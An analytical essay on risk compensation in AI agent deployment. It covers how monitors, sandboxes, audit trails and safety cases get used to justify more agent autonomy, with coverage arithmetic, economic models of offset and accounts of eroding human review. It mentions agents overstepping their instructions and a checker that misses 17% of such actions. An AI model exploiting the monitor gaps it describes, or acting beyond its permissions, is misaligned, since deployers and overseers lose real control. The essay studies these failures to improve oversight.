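# Risk compensation in AI deployment: when oversight is used to justify more autonomy

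## The question and the terms needed to ask it

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safeguard makes each risky act seem safer. Researchers have looked for it among drivers of safer cars and people who meet someone wearing a face mask. The same worry applies to AI agents, which act on computers instead of only answering questions. Companies safeguard these agents with monitors, activity logs, restricted computing environments and written safety arguments, and then let them do more with less human review. Whether total harm falls depends on how much the safeguards catch and how much extra freedom companies grant because of them.

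Kai Zhou, for example, is an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro who uses Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked users to approve most commands before it ran them. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Nuro's engineers hated these prompts, but the company thought it too dangerous to skip them. Anthropic then added "auto mode", in which an automatic checker blocks actions that look harmful. Zhou now uses it for all his coding, often with three or four sessions open at once. One night he started an agent at 10 p.m., and it worked until 5 a.m. and produced three sets of proposed code changes. "Only auto mode enables this kind of workload," he said.

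The story is an example of a safeguard being used as the reason for giving an agent more freedom. Vorwerck was writing about satisfied customers on Anthropic's own site, so we can't infer from it how often this happens or how well it usually goes. When the agent reviews other people's code on his behalf, Zhou still checks each review before it goes out, and Nuro's engineers ban the most dangerous commands outright. To judge whether the night run was reasonable, we would need to know which actions the checker examines, how often it misses a bad one, and what the agent could have damaged between ten and five.

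### Agents and their autonomy

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. The deployer is the person or organisation that decides what the agent may do and how closely anyone supervises it. The deployer may also be the company that built the agent. Several people in a firm can share the role. For example, management decides which modes engineers may use, and the engineer decides whether to leave the agent running unattended overnight.

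Autonomy is how much an agent may do without a person approving it, and it can grow in three ways. A deployer can widen the agent's permissions, for instance by letting it send email, or let it run unattended for a whole night instead of minutes. The stakes can also rise while everything else stays the same, as when an agent that has been editing a test database starts editing one that holds customers' records.

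Risk and autonomy do not have to rise together. Anthropic had its model Claude rate nearly a million agent actions from 1 to 10 for risk and, separately, for independence from human instructions. Sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for independence and 1.7 for risk, while moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. Anthropic could not tell which of the actions were simulations.

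*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy more narrowly, as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without user involvement. It treats the agent's tools separately, under the term agency. By these definitions, an agent that can only use a calculator but runs all day unsupervised has high autonomy and low agency. The broader meaning of autonomy suits a question about risk, because a deployer who trusts a safeguard can respond by adding tools as easily as by supervising the agent less.

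Their central argument, that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, holds on either meaning. A very capable agent may still have to ask before every step. Better models don't automatically get more autonomy; someone decides to grant it, and we can examine their reasons. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user, and the two most hands-off roles are approver and observer. An approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. In the night run, Zhou's role moved most of the way from approver to observer.

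### What each safeguard does

A safeguard, or oversight mechanism, is anything meant to prevent, detect, stop, undo or rule out harmful actions by an agent. Safeguards work in quite different ways, and a deployer who treats them as interchangeable will misjudge how much protection they provide together.

An approval prompt is a request for a person's permission before an agent takes an action. It can prevent any harm that the person recognises, so its value depends on that person's knowledge and attention. Passi and Singh, who studied agents in a computational biology laboratory, warn in *The Oversight Fallacy* that oversight becomes nominal when users have a prompt or a pause button but too little information to know when to use it. Some decisions also happen too quickly for a person to take part (*International AI Safety Report 2026*).

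A sandbox is a restricted computing environment that limits what an agent can reach. It prevents harm whether or not anyone is watching. For example, an agent without internet access cannot publish a company's source code online. But useful work often requires internet access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but laborious, since each new capability needs configuring and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. Widening an agent's permissions therefore often means opening the sandbox, which weakens its protection just as the agent gains autonomy.

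A monitor is a person or program that watches an agent's actions or reasoning and can flag or block them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes monitoring as mainly supporting detection and escalation, not reducing risk directly. Its effect therefore depends on whether an alarm brings a timely response. An alert at 3 a.m. does little if the only person who could act on it is asleep. Claude Code's checker avoids this problem by deciding whether to allow an action before the agent carries it out, which puts a program in the role of the human approver. Mykola Kondratiuk, a director at the games company Playtika, remarked in InfoQ's *Inside Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) that most governance documents still name a human in that role.

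An audit trail is a record of an agent's actions that people can examine afterwards. It doesn't stop any action by itself, but it can expose faults that a check of the results would miss. In an example from Passi and Singh, researchers asked an agent to average the walking speeds of a group of fruit flies. The agent's figures fell within the accepted range, and only a review of its steps showed that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group. Such reviews take work. In another case they cite, five agents worked together to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents, and the log of their messages ran to 7,230 words.

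A good record of a system's actions can help people undo a reversible action or prevent the next failure, but it can't reverse an action like sending an email. It can still make deployers bolder. Evan Magnussen, who manages platform engineering at the health company Garner Health, told Vorwerck that his team has "much more confidence" because of its standard workflows and its telemetry (automatically collected data on what the systems do).

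A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. It can show whether the other safeguards are enough and give a reviewer specific claims to challenge, but it does not block or record anything itself. It cannot rule out dangers that nobody has thought of, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that relying on it may therefore create a false sense of safety. It also covers only the stated use, so a safety case for an agent that drafts code for human review does not support the same agent once it can release the code itself.

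### Scope, recall and coverage

Suppose that an agent, over a year's work, would attempt 100 harmful actions. Its deployer installs a monitor that examines system commands and network traffic but ignores edits to project files. Of the 100 harmful actions, 80 are of a kind the monitor examines. That share, 80%, is its scope. The monitor stops 72 of those 80, so its recall is 90%, and the 8 it lets through are its false negatives. Coverage is scope multiplied by recall, the share of all harmful actions that the safeguard stops in time:

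0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72

The remaining 28 harmful actions go ahead. A deployer who hears that the monitor "catches 90%" and takes this for coverage will expect 10.

The mistake is easy to make because developers can measure recall on a set of test cases, while scope depends on everything the agent might do in a particular workplace. Anthropic reports that its checker missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, so recall was about 83% on a small sample. Anthropic lets edits inside the project folder skip the checker because developers can review them later through version control. The 17% miss rate does not measure how much harm those edits could cause.

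Coverage can also fall without any change to the monitor. If the deployer assigns the agent to tasks where only half of the potential harm lies in actions the monitor examines, coverage drops from 72% to 45%. An audit trail that no one reads has zero coverage, however complete it is.

The same figures can illustrate offset, the part of a safeguard's expected benefit that changed behaviour cancels. The deployer expected the monitor to cut harmful actions from 100 to 28, a benefit of 72. Pleased with the monitor, the deployer doubles the agent's workload. If harmful attempts double too, 56 get through and the benefit shrinks to 44. The offset is 28 out of 72, or 39%. This is a partial offset, while a full one would bring the total back to 100. If the work and the harmful attempts instead quadruple, 112 harmful actions get through and the offset is more than full. Each task is still much safer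 than before, so a company that tracks only incidents per task would see an improvement.

### Four things that are easy to confuse

A deployer who adds a safeguard and then reviews less may be right to do so. A warranted extension is added autonomy that the safeguard's coverage supports. The deployer gives up human review only for actions that the safeguard examines, and only as far as its recall keeps the expected harm within a limit chosen beforehand. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes a similar recommendation, that approval requirements be relaxed as agents prove reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". But an agent's reliability is separate from a safeguard's coverage, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. A reliable agent attempts fewer harmful actions, while a safeguard with good coverage stops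 more of the harmful actions that the agent does attempt.

Risk compensation means choosing to take more risk because a safeguard is in place. A deployer who grants an AI system more autonomy because of oversight is compensating, but the grant can still be "warranted", meaning that it is not too large. Compensation need not cancel the safeguard's whole benefit. Full cancellation is the prediction of a stronger theory, risk homeostasis, which holds that people adjust their behaviour to keep the danger they perceive at a preferred level.

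Complacency is a lapse of attention in which a person checks automation less than its real failure rate calls for. It can happen without any decision, as when a developer clicks "approve" on the sixtieth prompt without reading it. Zhou, by contrast, chose to leave his agent running overnight. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of earlier studies, complacency sets in when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice does not cure it.

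The review treats automation bias as an overlapping problem, in which a person follows an automated recommendation instead of checking, or misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. Training and instructions do not prevent this either. So better information about coverage might change a deployer's decision, but it is unlikely to keep a person's attention from wandering.

Moral hazard is taking risks because someone else bears the harm. The phrase comes from nineteenth-century insurance, and Jebari, Táíwò and colleagues (2021), in *From moral hazard to risk-response feedback*, show that its meaning has been disputed ever since. In their example, an owner declines to install fire protection because the building is insured. The insurance changes who pays for a fire but doesn't make one less likely or less destructive. A monitor, by contrast, is supposed to make the harm itself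 rarer, and a deployer who would suffer every loss could still respond to the monitor by taking more risk.

Some papers, including *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, nonetheless use the two terms as synonyms. Both can occur in AI deployment. If a company gives its agents wide autonomy and the employee nominally in charge takes the blame for failures, the company has a reason to take risks regardless of how good its monitor is.

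### Three claims to test

The suspicion that oversight ends up justifying too much autonomy contains three separate claims:

1. Safeguards lead deployers to grant agents more autonomy.
2. The autonomy they grant exceeds the safeguards' coverage.
3. Total harm rises, or falls by less than the safeguards alone would lead one to expect.

Claim 1 is about cause, so longer unattended runs are not enough to establish it. Agents have also become more capable, and deployers might have trusted them further anyway. Testing claim 2 means comparing what an agent may do with what its safeguards examine and catch. The claim can be true for a long time before anything goes wrong. Claim 3 needs a count of harms and a fair comparison, and much of the disagreement is about the comparison. Anthropic concedes that, given its miss rate, its checker is a substantial improvement for someone who had been running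 the agent with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who had been carefully approving every action. No known study tests all three claims on AI agents.

Claim 1 can be true and harmless. A fairly pure example of risk compensation comes from *People interact closer when a face mask is worn* (Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues, 2023). During the COVID-19 pandemic, experimenters asked pedestrians in Paris for directions, sometimes wearing a surgical mask and sometimes not. Over more than 4,500 encounters, pedestrians came an estimated 1 to 4 centimetres closer when the experimenter wore a mask. In a virtual-reality experiment with 64 people, the distance shrank by 12 to 18%. It shrank most among those who thought the mask made infection much less likely, and did not change reliably among those who thought it made no difference.

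The researchers then used their results in a model of contagion, with assumptions chosen to favour the worry about risk compensation. They assumed that the mask only halved the risk of infection and that people who already stood unusually close moved another 15 centimetres closer. The modelled risk was still lower with the mask than without it. The study did not count infections, so this part of the result depends on the model. A deployer starting another hundred AI sessions also faces no limit like the one on how close a pedestrian will stand to a stranger.

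## What theory predicts when a safeguard is added

The pedestrians in Paris kept a few centimetres less distance because they saw a mask as protection. Economists, psychologists and engineers have built theories of how much of a safety gain people offset by taking more risk, and some of these theories allow people to offset more than they gained. The theories disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about what people gain from extra risk and how accurately they see the danger.

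### Safety as a lower price

The best-known version comes from the economist Sam Peltzman, who wrote soon after American law began to require seat belts and other safety equipment in new cars. *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (Peltzman, 1975) argued that drivers took more risks because the equipment made accidents less harmful to them. Driving fast saves time but risks injury, so people drive faster when that risk falls.

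Suppose that speeding on the way to work saves a driver ten minutes, worth $5 to her, and adds one chance in 100,000 of a crash that would cost her $1 million. The added risk costs her $10 on average, so she doesn't speed. Safety equipment then cuts the cost of a crash to $400,000. The added risk now costs her $4 on average, which is less than the $5 she gains, so she speeds even if she judges the risk correctly.

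The argument predicts the direction of the response but not its size. If the equipment halves the expected harm from each risky act, total harm still falls unless drivers at least double the number of risky acts. Peltzman concluded from American death figures that drivers had cancelled the whole benefit, but other researchers soon disputed his reading of the data. In an interview decades later, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he still said that seat belts encourage reckless driving.

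Peltzman's theory also separates the person who chooses the risk from the people who suffer it. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) describes drivers as having a "demand for risk" that depends on what they could gain by driving harder and what they expect to lose in a crash. The deaths that offset the lives saved are largely those of people outside the car. A company is in a similar position to the driver if its sandbox protects its own servers while its agent emails customers, because the sandbox reduces what the company loses from a mistake but doesn't protect the customers.

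Evans (1991), in *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems*, put the range of possible responses into one equation:

actual safety change = (1 + f) × change expected if nobody alters their behaviour

Here f measures the behavioural response. If engineers expect new equipment to cut deaths by 10% and f is −0.4, deaths fall by 6%, because changes in behaviour offset 40% of the expected reduction. At f = −1 the offset is complete and deaths don't change, and below −1 they rise. If f is positive, people become more careful and deaths fall by more than the engineers expected. Evans objected to the name "risk compensation" because it implies a narrower range of responses and an explanation for them.

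In one experiment that Evans describes, drivers waited at a crossing and chose the last moment they would pull out in front of an oncoming car. The experimenters could restrict the acceleration of the drivers' car. Full acceleration gave drivers an extra half-second of safety margin, and they used up 0.37 seconds of it by accepting tighter gaps. So f was about −0.74, and about a quarter of the extra margin remained.

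Hedlund concluded, in a lecture surveying research on injury prevention, that people compensate in some settings and not in others. He named four conditions that might explain why f is near zero in one case and near −1 in another. As *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises them, they are how visible the safety measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a motive to change their behaviour, and how much control they have. Few drivers know about the steel beams inside their car doors, so the beams are unlikely to change how they drive. An engineer who has just switched on a monitor for a coding agent knows it is there, has probably read its catch rate, wants more work done, and can change the agent's permissions in a settings file. Hedlund's conditions therefore imply that deployers should compensate more than most drivers do. Peltzman's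 reasoning would fail for AI agents if deployers who met all four conditions did not increase the agents' autonomy.

### Risk as a thermostat

Gerald Wilde, a psychologist at Queen's University in Canada, proposed risk homeostasis, the stronger theory that people keep perceived danger at a preferred level. In his account, people choose this target level by weighing the benefits of risky behaviour against its drawbacks. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Accident Models* (2011) compares the process to a thermostat. An open window cools a house for a while, but the heating responds, and the average temperature changes only when someone resets the dial. Similarly, the theory predicts that better brakes or wider roads lower the accident rate only until drivers notice and speed up.

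The theory is about accidents per hour on the road or per head of population, so accidents per kilometre can still fall. When roads become safer, drivers can travel further and faster until each hour is as dangerous as before. For a company running AI agents, the equivalent would be fewer incidents per task but the same number per year.

The main objection to Wilde's theory is that it requires f in Evans's equation to equal −1 for every safety measure, once people have had time to adjust. Evans found responses ranging from measures that worked better than expected to measures that backfired. A defender can answer that where accidents fell permanently, the public must have lowered its target level of risk. But nobody measures the target separately from the accidents, so this answer could explain any result. People also can't hold a risk at a target level if they can't perceive it, and a driver's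 chance of dying on a given trip is so small that she could hardly notice it halve.

To test the theory on AI deployment, a company would have to write down beforehand how many incidents a year it was willing to accept. If it then added a monitor, kept that number and the rewards for speed unchanged, and still had fewer incidents several years later, the theory would have failed. Wilde recommended changing the level of risk people accept by rewarding them for accident-free work. The encyclopaedia entry concedes that such schemes lead people to hide minor accidents, which are easier to conceal than deaths. An AI deployer that decides what counts as an incident could hide more serious ones too.

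### One developer deciding how far to go

In 2024, the economist Philip Trammell modelled how a single AI developer would respond if other people made AI safer. His model does not rely on a target level of risk or an error of judgement, but it can produce a larger offset than Wilde predicted.

Other people have done an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its system is and how widely it deploys it. The probability that no catastrophe happens is

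P = exp(−C/S)

so survival is certain at C = 0 and becomes less likely as C grows, but more slowly when S is large. If the developer survives, it receives C + k. The constant k is the value of a world without its AI, compared with a catastrophe, which counts as zero. A developer that would rather have no AI than a catastrophe has a positive k. It chooses C to maximise

exp(−C/S) × (C + k)

Raising C by a little increases the payoff by a proportion 1/(C + k) and reduces the chance of survival by a proportion 1/S. The developer keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at C = S − k. If S is smaller than k, even the first step isn't worth the danger, and C stays at zero. Putting the chosen C back into the first formula gives the probability of survival once the developer has responded:

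P = exp(k/S − 1)

When k is positive, this falls as S rises. The table uses k = 1. Its last two columns add a limit of 3, beyond which extra capability is impossible or useless.

| Safety work S | C chosen, no limit | Survival | C chosen, limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 7 | 0.42 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 15 | 0.39 | 3 | 0.83 |

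If S rises from 2 to 4 and the developer leaves its system alone, survival rises from 61% to 78%. Instead, the developer triples C, and survival falls to 47%. The developer still prefers this outcome because its expected payoff rises from 1.21 to 1.89. Safety work has made capability less risky, much as seat belts made speed less risky, and this developer responds to a doubling of S by increasing C enough to more than cancel the safety gain.

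The result depends on k. At k = 0, the developer regards a world without AI as no better than a catastrophe and fully offsets any safety work, so the probability of survival stays at 37%. Below zero, it offsets only part of the work. Above zero, the developer has more to lose, but its response backfires because it started from no deployment and complete safety, so a safeguard that leads it to deploy can only add risk. Trammell gives the example of early aeroplanes. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes.

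Aviation later became very safe, and the limit in the table shows how that can happen. Up to S = 4, the developer turns each gain in safety into more capability. After that there is no more capability to gain, so further safety work only raises survival. Aviation has a similar limit, because even if a plane never crashed, flying it as recklessly as possible would save passengers only a few minutes and a little money. Recovery can be slow, though. With the limit at 3, survival doesn't return to 95% until S reaches about 58.

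The same formulas can describe an ordinary company deploying agents, with a ruinous accident in place of the catastrophe. The company's limit might be how much agent work it can use. Kai Zhou, the Nuro engineer who left an agent running overnight, woke up to three proposed code changes that someone had to read. Thirty would have been of little use if nobody had time to read more than three. But a company that also lets agents review the code raises the limit, so the offset can start again.

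The effect of a safeguard also depends on which uses it protects. Trammell's strongest results assume that safety work helps at every level of capability, so that doubling S lets the developer double C at the same risk. A monitor that covers every new task an agent takes on comes close to meeting this assumption. A sandbox protects only while the agent stays inside it, so it adds little incentive to give the agent jobs outside. Under his model, the better safeguards are therefore those that make a system's present use much safer without also making bolder uses safer.

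A developer that has already fixed its plans can't respond to a new safeguard, so at first the safeguard delivers its full benefit. Measurements from the first month would then overstate the lasting benefit. Trammell expects offsets to be partial in most real cases, because of such delays and because most activities have limits.

The prediction that a safeguard will backfire fails if fear of harm wasn't what held the deployer back. A company that already runs as many agents as it can afford, for example, won't run more because it has added a monitor. This could be tested by switching the monitor off for a time. If the company then ran its agents exactly as before, the monitor can't have been the reason it took those risks.

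### Adding rivals

Competition gives developers a further reason to use safety gains to increase performance. In *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022) ask whether breakthroughs in AI safety will always lead to safer AI systems. Modeling Cooperation, the group that helped build the app, explains the model with a curve showing the highest performance a company can reach at each level of safety. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a system with the same performance is now safer. But a company can also choose a system on the new curve that performs better and is riskier than the one it would have chosen before, and if its rivals do this and it doesn't, it loses to them.

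In the model, companies can respond to a safety breakthrough by becoming less cautious, which can cancel its whole benefit. Safety improvements reliably help once companies reach a "performance boundary", where more performance costs too much to be worth pursuing. A small improvement therefore does the most good among companies that don't care about safety, because they are already at the boundary. More cautious companies still have room to take more risk, so only large improvements are sure to help there.

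Modeling Cooperation considers a reversal, in which total risk ends up higher than before the breakthrough, very unlikely in practice. In their model, it requires an improvement that works at all levels of performance and a particular rule for deciding who wins. Trammell's model produces a reversal even without rival developers, but he too assumes that safety work helps at all levels, and he lets the gains from capability grow forever. In both models, safeguards help once performance can't usefully grow. The models differ on how often developers are far from that point, an empirical question that can't be answered from either model.

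Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give a more explicit version in which each company divides its computing power between performance and safety. Performance grows with the compute spent on it to the power β. Safety grows with its own compute to the power α but shrinks as performance rises, at a rate θ. If a company multiplies both budgets by c, its safety changes by a factor of

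c^(α − θβ)

Suppose that α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, so that better systems are considerably harder to make safe. Doubling both budgets then multiplies safety, meaning the odds of avoiding a disaster, by 0.84. A company can therefore spend twice as much on safety and end up less safe. Among identical competitors, cheaper compute lowers safety whenever θ is greater than α/β. A very large subsidy to one company raises safety, because a company that is certain to win can be careful without losing.

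Jensen and colleagues distinguish between performance gained through investment and performance gained through a choice about how a system is used, such as letting a self-driving car leave the motorway for city streets. They expect the second kind to reduce safety, since the same level of safety is harder to achieve on a city street. Granting an agent more autonomy is very similar to this second kind.

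In a newer model, safety progress can encourage restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, consider two firms that choose how fast to advance while safety research progresses at a steady, independent rate. There is no risk as long as the leading firm's capability stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, a disaster could end both firms' profits. The firms can race at full speed or "pace", moving only as fast as safety allows.

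Suppose two evenly matched firms could raise their profits by 20% a year by racing, and safety research moves at half their top speed. Pacing themselves to safety research would then cost them about 10 percentage points of growth, so both would be better off pacing if racing carried a yearly disaster risk of more than about 10%. If safety research sped up to three-quarters of their top speed, pacing would cost only 5 points, and a 5% risk would be enough to justify it. Faster safety progress therefore reduces the profit growth firms give up by pacing. They still use all of that progress to build more capable systems, but they never go beyond what it supports, so this is a warranted extension.

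Either firm may still break away, even if both would be better off holding back together. Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can. Pacing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal systems, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before its rival notices. Their work responds to a September 2026 call by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to slow AI development so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several rival firms supported the call. If firms do hold back because they fear a disaster, Trammell's model suggests that this is also when new safeguards most tempt them to take more risk.

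All of these models assume that firms respond to the level of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people's position in a simulated AI race affected whether they chose unsafe development more than the level of risk did. If real developers behave like this, a monitor that lowers the risk wouldn't by itself make them bolder. They would develop unsafely when they fell behind, with or without the monitor.

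### When the deployer misjudges the coverage

A deployer who knows exactly what a safeguard catches might still choose more risk, but it would do so knowingly. The result is worse when the deployer is wrong about how much the safeguard catches. All the numbers in the following example are illustrative.

An agent carries out 100 harmful actions a year, and the company that runs it has decided that it can live with this. It then installs a monitor with 80% recall but only 60% scope. Coverage is 48%, so 52 harmful actions still go through. The company has heard "80%" and expects 20. It reasons that it can give the agent five times as much unattended work and be back at the familiar 100. In fact it gets

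5 × 52 = 260

harmful actions, or 2.6 times the old level. To break even it should have stopped at 1/0.52, or 1.92 times the original work.

More generally, a company that believes coverage is b when it is really c, and expands until harm seems unchanged, multiplies its actual harm by

(1 − c)/(1 − b)

Under this formula, overestimating a monitor's catch rate by five percentage points does more harm when the monitor is better. A company that thinks its monitor catches 50% when it catches 45% ends up with 10% more harm than it expected. If the company thinks the monitor catches 95% when it catches 90%, it ends up with twice the harm it expected, because it expanded twentyfold based on that estimate. Companies therefore need to measure a safeguard more exactly as it improves, which is when they may feel least need to check it.

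Trammell's model gives a similar result. If the developer with k = 1 believes that others have done twice as much safety work as they have, at S = 2 it chooses a C of 3 instead of 1, which lowers its chance of survival from 61% to 22%.

In Wilde's theory, experience corrects such mistakes, because people see more accidents and become careful again. But our company learns about harmful actions largely from the monitor. With five times the work, the agent attempts 500 harmful actions and the monitor blocks 240 of them, when the company expected it to block 400. The company could conclude that the monitor catches less than advertised, or that the agent has become better behaved. It prefers the second conclusion, so it estimates that the agent attempted only 300 harmful actions and that 60 got through. Since 60 is below the 100 it would accept, it expands again. By the time it estimates that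 100 are getting through each year, the agent has more than eight times its original workload and the actual number is 433.

*The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a related mathematical result by De Véricourt and Gurkan that supervisors may stay uncertain about a machine's quality indefinitely because of which cases they verify and how little they experiment. In our example, the company could avoid this by having people inspect a random sample of the actions that the monitor let through. They would find harmful edits that the monitor never examines, and the prediction of runaway harm would be wrong.

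A road-safety study that Evans reports may be a real case of misjudged coverage. Researchers in the 1970s compared 400 painted pedestrian crossings with 400 unpainted ones over five years. Per person crossing, cars struck about twice as many pedestrians on the painted ones. Evans attributes this to the paint making pedestrians feel secure without making approaching drivers more careful.

The illustrative calculation also assumes that five times the work brings five times the harm, which may be too optimistic for long runs. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) model agent errors with a Hawkes process, a formula in which one event makes others more likely, first used for events such as earthquakes. A coding agent that misreads a failed test may edit the wrong file and then misread the result of that edit too. If each error leads to half another error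 on average, one initial error grows into a chain of two on average. A person can break the chain by stepping in early, but it can continue through an overnight run. On records from coding agents, Yan and colleagues predicted errors better when they accounted for earlier ones. The dataset was small, with 52 incidents in the 78 test sessions, and it doesn't establish that one error caused the next.

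Yan and colleagues use the model to work out when a person should take control from an agent and when to hand it back. In simulations, a policy based on recent incidents did better than leaving either the human or the agent in charge throughout. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) offers a related theory that links the time before someone should intervene to the complexity of the work and how fast the agent's behaviour drifts. Both describe what a careful deployer ought to do. But Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, which isn't true at a company that has mistaken recall for coverage.

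### When better agents weaken the human check

An agent can also gain autonomy without anyone granting it, if the people who are supposed to check it stop doing so. In two recent models, this gets harder to prevent as the agent improves.

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes a worker who receives an AI's answer, can spend effort looking for errors, and earns more when the final answer is right. Suppose the AI is wrong 10% of the time and careful checking would catch half of its errors. Checking then corrects 5 answers in 100. If the AI improves and is wrong only 1% of the time, the same effort corrects 1 answer in 200, so the employer must offer ten times the bonus to make checking worthwhile. The necessary bonus grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection. A deployer who pays reviewers for accuracy alone should therefore expect even sensible reviewers to stop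 checking as the AI improves. The incentive does not disappear if the employer rewards the checking itself, for instance by planting known errors and paying for each one that reviewers find.

Skill can wear away as well. In *The Institutional Window* (2026), people keep their skill by working on cases in which the AI fails, and lose it on the cases they leave to the AI. To stay level, they must handle at least the following share of cases themselves:

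γ/(φπ + γ)

Here π is the AI's failure rate, φ is how much people learn from a failure, and γ is how fast unused skill fades. As π falls, the share approaches 100%. For radiology, where the AI is good, the estimate is 92%, so a hospital would have to forgo most of the AI's help to keep doctors who could manage without it. The figure drops to 67% if checking a correct AI answer teaches half as much as catching a wrong one. That learning rate is an assumption, and the case for preserving skill this way depends heavily on it.

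These models matter for coverage because companies tend to assume that human review stays constant. A company may add a monitor to an agent whose work people also review, and count both protections in full. If the monitor lets fewer errors reach the reviewers, they have less reason to look for errors and less practice doing so, so their review protects less than the company assumes.

### Drift without a decision

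Peltzman, Wilde and Trammell all describe somebody choosing a level of risk. Researchers who study industrial accidents often find no such person. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen, in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), pictured an organisation moving inside a space with three boundaries. It goes bankrupt if it crosses the first, overworks its staff if it crosses the second, and has an accident if it crosses the third. Managers move it away from the first boundary by cutting costs, and workers move it away from the second by looking for easier ways to do their jobs. Together, these changes make it drift towards the third, which nobody can see clearly until they have crossed it.

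Rasmussen thought that systems with several layers of defence were especially prone to this. When one layer weakens, the others hold and nothing happens, so people conclude that the weakened layer was unnecessary. Suppose a monitor stops 72 of 100 harmful actions and human reviewers catch half of the remaining 28, leaving 14. The reviewers are busy and the monitor lets few harmful actions reach them, so they start to skim and soon catch only one in ten. Meanwhile, the engineers know that people review everything anyway, so they make the monitor less sensitive to reduce false alarms, and it now stops only 60. Harmful actions that get past both safeguards rise from 14 to 36, although nobody has decided to take more risk and the company still has both safeguards.

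He was sceptical of simply widening the safety margin, because an organisation under pressure will use it up. He preferred to make the boundary visible and let people learn how to work near it. For an AI deployer, that could mean publishing which actions the monitor doesn't examine, so that reviewers know where they are the only defence. A company that kept every layer as strong as on the day it was installed, despite years of heavy cost pressure and no regulator watching, would contradict his account.

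David Woods, who studies how people work with complex technology, describes a similar effect in what he calls the law of stretched systems. Organisations run at the limit of their capacity, and when a new technology gives them some slack, they use it to work harder and faster. This requires only pressure to produce, not a target level of risk. The law predicts that a company with a new monitor will soon run more agents on tighter schedules, leaving people less time to recover when something goes wrong. The prediction fails if a company keeps the slack, for example by adding the monitor without changing the workload or the number of reviewers. Usage logs can show whether companies do this, although better agents could also cause a rise in workload.

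Human oversight can lead to more autonomy without making anyone feel safer, as Ben Green describes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help decide on bail or welfare benefits. He argued that people generally can't do what the policies ask because they are poor at telling good algorithmic advice from bad. The policies still make it acceptable to use flawed algorithms, because an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge. The agency can also easily blame that person when something goes wrong.

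In Peltzman's theory, a safeguard leads to more risk because it actually lowers the expected harm of each risky act. In Green's, a safeguard with almost no coverage can still lead to more risk because it satisfies critics. An official who privately doubts the oversight can still use it to get an algorithm approved. Better information about coverage would help the company that misread its monitor, but in Green's theory it might change nothing unless the critics get it too.

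*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) makes a related complaint about AI developers, who choose which risks to consider, set the thresholds, and then judge whether their own protections are good enough. The paper accepts that these protections are necessary, but objects that developers end up deciding which risks are tolerable when that decision belongs to society.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to show evidence that people can oversee that particular algorithm effectively, and submit the evidence to public review. The proposal also suggests a test of his theory. If agencies adopted the same algorithms just as readily where no rule promised human oversight, the promise wasn't what made the algorithms acceptable.

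## Crash statistics on drivers in safer cars

Testing Green's theory would require finding agencies that adopt the same algorithm under different rules. Road-safety researchers have had similar data for decades, because American states passed seat-belt laws in different years and the police record almost every death on the road. These data can show whether total harm fell after a safeguard took effect, which is the third claim applied to drivers. They are weaker evidence for the first claim, because a count of deaths doesn't show whether anyone chose to drive differently.

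### Peltzman's result and the re-analyses

Peltzman's 1975 study examined the American rules that, from the mid-1960s, required new cars to have seat belts, padded dashboards, energy-absorbing steering columns and other safety equipment. Engineering studies implied that deaths would have been about 20% higher without this equipment. Peltzman fitted a statistical model to death rates from the years before regulation, using factors such as income, alcohol, speed and the number of young drivers, and projected it forward to estimate how many people would have died without the rules. His most confident conclusion, which the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023) quotes, was that "auto safety regulation has not affected the highway death rate". The figures suggested that some car occupants had survived at the expense of more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

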